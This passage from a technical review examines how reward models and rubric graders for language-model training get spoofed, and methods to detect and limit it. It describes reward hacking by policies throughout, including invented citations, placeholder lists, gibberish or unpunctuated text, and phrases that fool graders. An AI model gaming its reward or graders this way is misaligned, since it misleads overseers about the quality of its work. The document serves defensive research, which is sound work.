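The hallucination experiment has no matched comparison with an ordinary reward model. *ODIN* (2024) provides one for a much simpler concept, the length of a response. To stop the reward from favouring long answers, the proposed reward model computes two scores from the same internal representation, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and learns from human preferences in the usual way, using their sum. Training also minimizes

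|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

which makes the length score follow the number of tokens and the quality score ignore it. A further term keeps the weights behind the two scores perpendicular. Developers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone.

"Quality" remains a single opaque score, so this isn't a concept bottleneck. It does test part of the argument for concept bottlenecks, which is that separating out a named property lets people decide how much weight to give it (here, none).

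The separation worked well on existing responses. A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy at predicting human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people had preferred the shorter response, the new model's accuracy was only 45.4%, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model. Those pairs may be harder to judge, or the quality score may still depend on features that tend to accompany length.

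*ODIN* also reports on policies trained from the chat model Vicuna-7B for up to 702 steps, using one of two reinforcement learning algorithms. GPT-4 compared their responses with Vicuna's on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 can favour long answers, the comparison matched policies by average length. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality score beat the best trained on the ordinary reward, even though the ordinary reward had more tuning and explicit length penalties. Eight students who rated responses of similar length also preferred the policies trained on the quality score.

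The judges here were independent, since neither GPT-4 nor the students supplied the reward. However, the comparison takes the best results from many runs and checkpoints, so it shows what developers can achieve by choosing carefully, not how often a typical run goes wrong. Length is also unusually easy to separate because a program can count tokens exactly, which isn't possible for unjustified confidence or flattery. *ODIN* leaves other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

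### Rubrics against an overall rating

Checklist-style rubrics cover many more concepts. Gunjal and colleagues compared them with an overall rating by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on each kind of reward, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric version, it rated responses the same way but was given a rubric for the prompt. The rubric version scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

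GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from that grader could have gained on HealthBench without becoming more useful. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, but it is more independent evidence because that test has an answer key. It shows that the rubrics did more than raise the grader's scores, although GPQA-Diamond tests choosing the right option rather than writing a complete and honest answer.

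A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What GPT-4o-mini saw when rating a response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

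A rubric added about 8 points when no reference answer was available and 4 when one was. Splitting a vague idea of quality into criteria therefore seems to help, but some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the models that wrote the automatic rubrics, which were stronger than GPT-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric version significantly outperformed rating against a reference answer, but the table shows a difference of only 0.3 points.

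None of the rubric versions in the table is a strict concept bottleneck. The version closest to a fixed concept list applied the same equally weighted general criteria to every prompt, such as concise wording and correct information, and did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires, such as a specific warning about a drug. Their best results therefore support detailed, prompt-specific checklists more than a short list like the ten concepts of the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model.

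Final scores can also improve despite spoofing. Mahmoud and colleagues later found a lot of false credit when GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately, and much less with a stronger verifier. Exact checks can replace some of these judgments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a training method that uses exact checks for problems with known answers and rubrics for open questions. The combination did better than either alone.

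### An accurate reward that nobody optimized

Some concept-based rewards have done well only on fixed sets of responses. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a language model. Its reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is a weight learned from human preferences. One of the smaller versions has about 49,000 features, at most 144 of which are active for any response. The formula has the shape of a concept-bottleneck reward, but nobody chose the concepts. GPT-4o named the features after training by reading texts that activated them.

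The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks good responses above bad ones. An ordinary reward model from Skywork, with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's learned weights with random ones before training the reward model, the score fell to 68.4, so the learned features contributed to its accuracy. They also changed the weight of one safety feature, which raised the scores of safe responses and left most other scores nearly the same.

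The SARM results do not test resistance to spoofing, because no policy was trained on SARM in those experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues studied reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary data but diverged once optimization began.

A policy might exploit one of SARM's published features, which GPT-4o named "ethical considerations" and which has a positive weight. The feature responds to warnings about sharing private information, but also to the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The policy that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained with a planted bias towards a warm tone learned to end its answers in much the same way. SARM also scores a response using only the activations at its final token, so a closing sentence might have an unusually large influence. Training a policy on SARM would show whether this feature can be exploited or is just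 harmlessly misnamed.

### Concepts read from a game's memory

Rewards can avoid learned predictors altogether when software already records the concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents called SCoBots on nine Atari games. Each agent chooses its actions from named concepts, such as the positions of objects and the distances between them. The bottleneck is therefore mainly in the policy, but the same concepts can also supply rewards:

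R = Σ αₖgₖ

where gₖ is the value of a concept and αₖ is a weight that a person chooses.

In the game *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents trained on the ordinary score stayed there. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, the agents completed the level every time in their evaluation. In *Skiing*, agents trained on the ordinary score did worse than random play, while rewards for speed and for progress towards the flags brought them to human level.

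These agents trained for 20 million frames and were judged on whether they succeeded in the games themselves, so both the training and the evaluation were substantial. But they had no learned predictor to fool, because the OCAtari tool read the objects' positions from the game's memory and fixed formulas calculated the distances. An agent could earn credit for bringing the kangaroo closer to her joey only by doing so, though it could still exploit a badly designed formula, just as agents had exploited the points for punching monkeys.

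Delfosse and colleagues also simulated an imperfect object detector. It missed objects 5% of the time and added random errors to their positions, typically of about 3 pixels. Agents with neural-network policies learned about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*. This is good evidence that these agents can tolerate random errors, but they could not cause the errors by how they moved. A learned detector might consistently misjudge certain scenes, and an agent could learn to create those scenes.

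The named concepts also helped people find a mistake in the policy. In *Pong*, the agent's decision rules showed that it was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent tracks the ball so closely that their vertical positions were more than 99% correlated. When the researchers hid the opponent, both SCoBots and ordinary agents played no better than random. Maps of the pixels that influenced the ordinary agents had not revealed the mistake, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball. Removing the opponent from the SCoBots' concept list and retraining solved the problem.

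### What the successful runs have in common

The predictors or formulas in these successful runs did not change while the policy trained. This can't fully explain the successes, because most of the verifiers and detectors in the failed runs did not change either.

The rewards also drew on information that the policy could not easily fake. A program counted tokens, object positions came from the games' memory, and reference answers shaped the best automatic rubrics. This protection was less direct in the hallucination experiment, where the probes' input was only the text, although web search informed the labels used to train them.

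These policies could also improve at the task itself. The starting Gemma model already corrected or retracted some false claims properly, and the *Kangaroo* agent earned reward for each move towards the joey, long before it could finish the level. For the image generator that wrote "sixx", however, the trick was probably easier to learn than the task. Predictors with the same error rate may therefore be safe to train on for one task and unsafe for another.

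The language-model runs may also have stopped before spoofing became the easier way to gain reward. The hallucination policy was still learning to fix more claims when its training ended at step 360, and the longest runs in *ODIN* ended at step 702. Neither result shows how well the predictors would hold up under longer training.

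## Detecting and limiting spoofing during training

Scoring each concept again with a stronger predictor can show whether the policy spoofed any of the original predictors and, if so, which ones. Developers can then repair or replace those predictors, or stop rewarding the concepts.

### Auditing one concept at a time

Before training, developers set aside some prompts and choose a stronger judge that plays no part in the reward. At regular intervals, the current policy answers these prompts, and both the training predictors and the stronger judge score every concept in every answer. Developers then check how far the gap between the two scores has grown for each concept since training began. Suppose they find these averages after 300 steps:

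| Concept | Weight | Predictor's score | Stronger judge's score | Reward from new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.005 |
| Cites a source | 0.3 | 0.30 → 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.35 | 0.150 |
| Readable | 0.2 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.006 |

The reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.77, and about two thirds of that rise is new error, nearly all of it from citations. The developers would next read answers on which the two citation scores disagree, and might find that the policy has started inventing sources.

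If a policy is getting false credit for citing sources, developers could have a program look up each source, or retrain the predictor on the answers it wrongly credited. If neither works, they can remove the concept from the reward, but the reward then no longer encourages the policy to cite sources. Removing the concept also doesn't undo the habit the policy has learned, so it is safer to resume training from a version saved before the false credit began to rise. It is also safer to keep auditing, because the policy may next exploit another concept.

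Small samples can make false credit seem to rise when it hasn't. With 400 answers at each check, a rise from 10% to 15% is only about two standard errors. If the developers track ten concepts, they have roughly a one in five chance of seeing false credit rise that much on at least one of them by luck. With 1,000 answers, the same rise is more than three standard errors.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, carried out much of this audit on rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and tested it every 20 steps on questions from other benchmarks. They also graded the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run. On HealthBench-Hard, the difficult subset of HealthBench, the model's score as graded by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score as graded by GPT-4o-mini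 kept rising to 72%.

At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the medical criteria with a positive weight, while Claude credited 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini gave false credit on 41.5% of these criteria and missed 2.5%. On the positively weighted science criteria, it gave false credit on 43.4% and missed 0.1%. Almost all of its errors therefore favoured the policy.

It is less clear which criteria received the false credit. Each rubric's criteria apply to only one prompt, so Yang and colleagues grouped the criteria by type. They report Claude's pass rate for each type, but not the false credit. In medicine, Claude's pass rates were lowest for taking the context into account (31.3%) and for communication (35.4%). In science, they were lowest for citations (0.5%) and comparisons (41.9%). GPT-4o-mini may also have rejected some of these criteria, although it rejected only about one in ten overall.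 The late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

Developers could use signals that take fewer resources, such as the self-internalization gap or a log-reading agent like RHDA, to decide when to run an extra audit. However, if developers keep repairing predictors until they pass the stronger judge's checks, they may select for answers that fool the judge as well, so people should check a sample themselves. Re-judging the listed concepts also can't reveal a missing concept, such as broken objects, for which Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward.

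### Replacing judgments with exact checks

Some easily spoofed concepts don't need a learned judgment. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes RLR³, a method for questions about images. If a criterion requires a particular time, a language model copies the time from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct time, because it might copy that instead. It isn't given the image either, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with an answer it never gave. For criteria that no program can check, the same model judges the response against a written reference, again without the image.

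To test these precautions, the researchers constructed 250 bad responses of each of four kinds and measured how often criteria received credit wrongly:

| Setting | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Model sees the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
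| No exact checks | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was between 94.6% and 95.3% in every setting, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed these differences. The precautions helped only moderately. On adversarial responses, the full method gave false credit on 21.4% of the criteria with exact checks, compared with 13.7% of those that the language model judged. The program's comparison is exact, but a response can still cause the language model to extract a value that the response never gave as its answer.

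Policies trained with RLR³ averaged 77.7 to 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies rewarded only for the final answer. The starting model scored 73.5. The benchmarks mostly test final answers, so the gain is probably real. But the comparison doesn't include a policy trained on an ordinary rubric reward, so the results don't show how much the exact checks and hidden information contributed.

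RLR³ also addresses bad weights by giving no reward to a response that fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the others. As with Trust-Anchored Gating, this increases the reward a policy can gain from false credit on an essential criterion. Other models write the rubrics before training, so the policy can still neglect anything the rubrics leave out.

### Retraining on outputs that fooled the predictor

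When a concept needs a learned predictor, developers can retrain that predictor on the policy's latest outputs. They collect answers the predictor wrongly credited, correct the labels, and continue training the policy with the retrained predictor. The corrections must come from people or a stronger judge, not from the reward model's own rankings, which Huang and colleagues' method uses. Even with good labels, this approach fixes a weakness only after the policy has begun to exploit it.

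Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for weaknesses in advance by training a separate policy to attack the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, works on ordinary reward models without named concepts. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from a second reward model. The attacking policy receives

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ > T

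where T is the average R₁ score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that fails the condition always earns less than one that meets it. With λ set between 8 and 12, the attacker earns most by writing something that the second model rates as terrible but the first still rates above average.

People judged 50 attacks on each of three leading reward models. They agreed that the attack was worse than the response it outscored in 100% of cases for a Skywork model, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B to text without punctuation.

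These attacks also show the danger of using a model as the stronger judge. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for Llama, which had to pick the same response regardless of the order in which it read them. But Bukharin and colleagues caution that the attacks may fool model judges too.

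To retrain a reward model, they paired each successful attack with an above-average response from the starting policy and labeled the attack as worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attacks no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

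Policies trained on the improved reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In an experiment with a known gold reward, their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The method used about three times as much compute as ordinary training. An ordinary run took 224 hours on A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of attack and retraining added about the same amount, for a total of 672 hours.

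Applying this to concept predictors makes labeling harder. Bukharin and colleagues could assume that a gibberish response was worse overall, but such a response may still be safe or cite a real source, so somebody would have to judge which concepts each attack lacks. Training a separate attacker for each of ten predictors over two rounds would also take about 3,800 hours if each attacker took the same number of hours, so it would make sense to start with the concepts that an audit has flagged.

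Retraining may also protect only against the kinds of mistake it covers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models and search models against attacks such as misspellings, word swaps and inserted sentences in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Combining methods worked better, and they report that this also reduced reward hacking. These results are another reason not to rely on the small image changes that Sinha and colleagues used to train concept classifiers.

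One of the methods in the combination avoids the labelling problem by inserting an unrelated sentence into a response and penalizing the reward model if the score goes up. The same rule could train concept predictors to ignore "The response meets the rubric criteria", since that sentence doesn't make an answer more correct or complete.

All of this retraining addresses predictor error, but it doesn't change the concept weights or add missing concepts. A policy can still exploit mistakes that the search never found. Adv-RM can miss a response that both reward models overrate, because it looks for responses on which they disagree.

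### Leaving out criteria at random

The method after which *Rubric Dropout* is named doesn't require developers to know which criteria are failing. At each training step, it removes a random share f of a rubric's criteria from the reward, keeping at least three:

r = Σ mₖwₖĉₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

where mₖ is 1 if criterion k stays and 0 if it doesn't. All 16 responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. The verifier grades the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method adds no judging cost.

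The results below are for Qwen3-8B. All figures except the best scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Measure | No dropout | f ≈ 30% | f ≈ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: Claude's score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical: false credit | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Medical: best score at any step | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Science: Claude's score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science: false credit | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |
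| Science: best score at any step | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points higher than the dropout run scored later in training. But developers need a trusted judge to find that point, and dropout doesn't require one.

The medical gains may be due to chance. The largest, 3 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without it. When Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run, the model scored 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it also comes from single runs.

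Dropout adds noise but doesn't change, on average, which responses training favours, apart from effects of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. Suppose each criterion has the same weight and a 50% chance of staying. If a response's advantage comes from n criteria, the noise is 1/√n times the average advantage. That is 100% for a trick that exploits one criterion, but only 32% for a phrase that exploits ten. By this reasoning, dropout gives the least protection against errors shared across criteria, which are the most dangerous.

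Independent dropout also works poorly when several criteria repeat a requirement. In one medical rubric, several criteria with slightly different wording require the typical age of children with a certain elbow injury. If three criteria reward the same content, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout raises this rate to 50% by grouping criteria with similar wording and removing them together. It beat independent dropout in all six of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two medical dropout runs with the 4-billion-parameter model. The stronger run beat both of the corresponding Block Dropout runs.

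Rubric Dropout therefore mainly addresses predictor error on individual criteria. It can't restore a quality that no criterion mentions. It also didn't help with the science criteria about citations, and Claude still accepted no more than 0.5% of those.

### Watching the balance between concepts

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses changes in the balance of a reward as a warning sign. Its preference model compares responses along three axes. The axes are learned and have no official names, so this isn't a concept bottleneck, but Umer and colleagues think one roughly contrasts helpfulness with verbosity, another accuracy with fluency, and the third safety with directness. The preference model stays frozen while the policy trains. The method standardizes each axis separately before adding them up, much like GDPO.

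It also tracks how much responses to the same prompt differ on each axis. If αₗ(t) is axis l's share of the total variance at step t, the drift is

D(t) = Σ αₗ(t) ln(αₗ(t)/αₗ(0))

When drift exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of axes whose share of the variance has grown, raises the weight of those whose share has shrunk, and strengthens the KL penalty. If the three axes start with equal shares and one grows while the other two shrink equally, the controller acts once the growing axis reaches about 64% of the variance.

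Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with reference answers, correcting for length. After one pass through the training data, the policy's win rate was about 50% with or without the controller. After three, it was 56.5% with the controller and 52.8% without, and after five the gap was 8.7 points. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model reached 41.9% after three passes.

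The controller may not have caused the gain at three passes. Without it, drift at the end of training was only 0.11, well below the level that triggers the controller. Drift may have been higher earlier in the run, but the final figure alone doesn't explain the gain.

The method is better suited to correcting weights than to catching spoofing. A phrase that raises every axis equally leaves each axis's share of the variance unchanged. Once every response uses the same trick on one axis, the responses no longer differ on that axis, so its share of the variance falls and the controller may raise its weight. Real progress on one axis can also look like drift, and when Umer and colleagues set the threshold very low, the policy did worse than with no controller.

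For a concept-bottleneck reward, the same measurement might work better as an alarm. If one named concept's share changed suddenly, an auditor would know which concept to re-judge first. The preference model's errors and omissions would remain, as Umer and colleagues acknowledge.

### Lowering the reward for uncertain scores

A predictor that estimates its own uncertainty could make unfamiliar outputs less attractive to the policy. If μₖ is the average score it predicts for concept k and σₖ the standard deviation, the reward could be

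r = Σ wₖμₖ − λ Σ |wₖ|σₖ

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The absolute value ensures that uncertainty also lowers the reward when a concept has a negative weight. Suppose correctness is the only concept, with a weight of 1, and λ is 1:

| Answer | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in a familiar style | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Gibberish that the predictor overrates | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
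| Correct, in an unfamiliar style | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, with a phrase that fools the predictor | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The penalty ranks the gibberish below the familiar correct answer, as intended. It also discourages good answers in a new style, so it may hold back real improvement.

Laguna and colleagues' reward model already produces the means and variances needed for a penalty, but they used the variances only to decide which labels to collect. Collecting the labels with the highest variance was not clearly better than collecting labels at random, so the variance may be a poor guide to what the model still needs to learn.

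The closest test of an uncertainty penalty comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who measured uncertainty by the disagreement between ordinary reward models. One of their baselines trained policies on the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the experiment with a known gold reward, policies trained on reward models from their method, Adv-RM, did at least as well as that baseline. Bukharin and colleagues also found that the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 among the starting policy's responses, so a penalty there would mostly add noise. The correlation was −0.70 among Adv-RM's attacks, but Adv-RM had searched for responses that one model scored highly and the other scored low.

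The last row of the table shows why a variance penalty fails when the predictor is confidently wrong. The predictor computes its mean and variance from the same internal representation of the text. If a misleading phrase makes that representation resemble those of correct answers from the training data, the predictor will output a high score with low variance. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake. Training then favours confident errors, which keep their full reward, over errors that the penalty catches.
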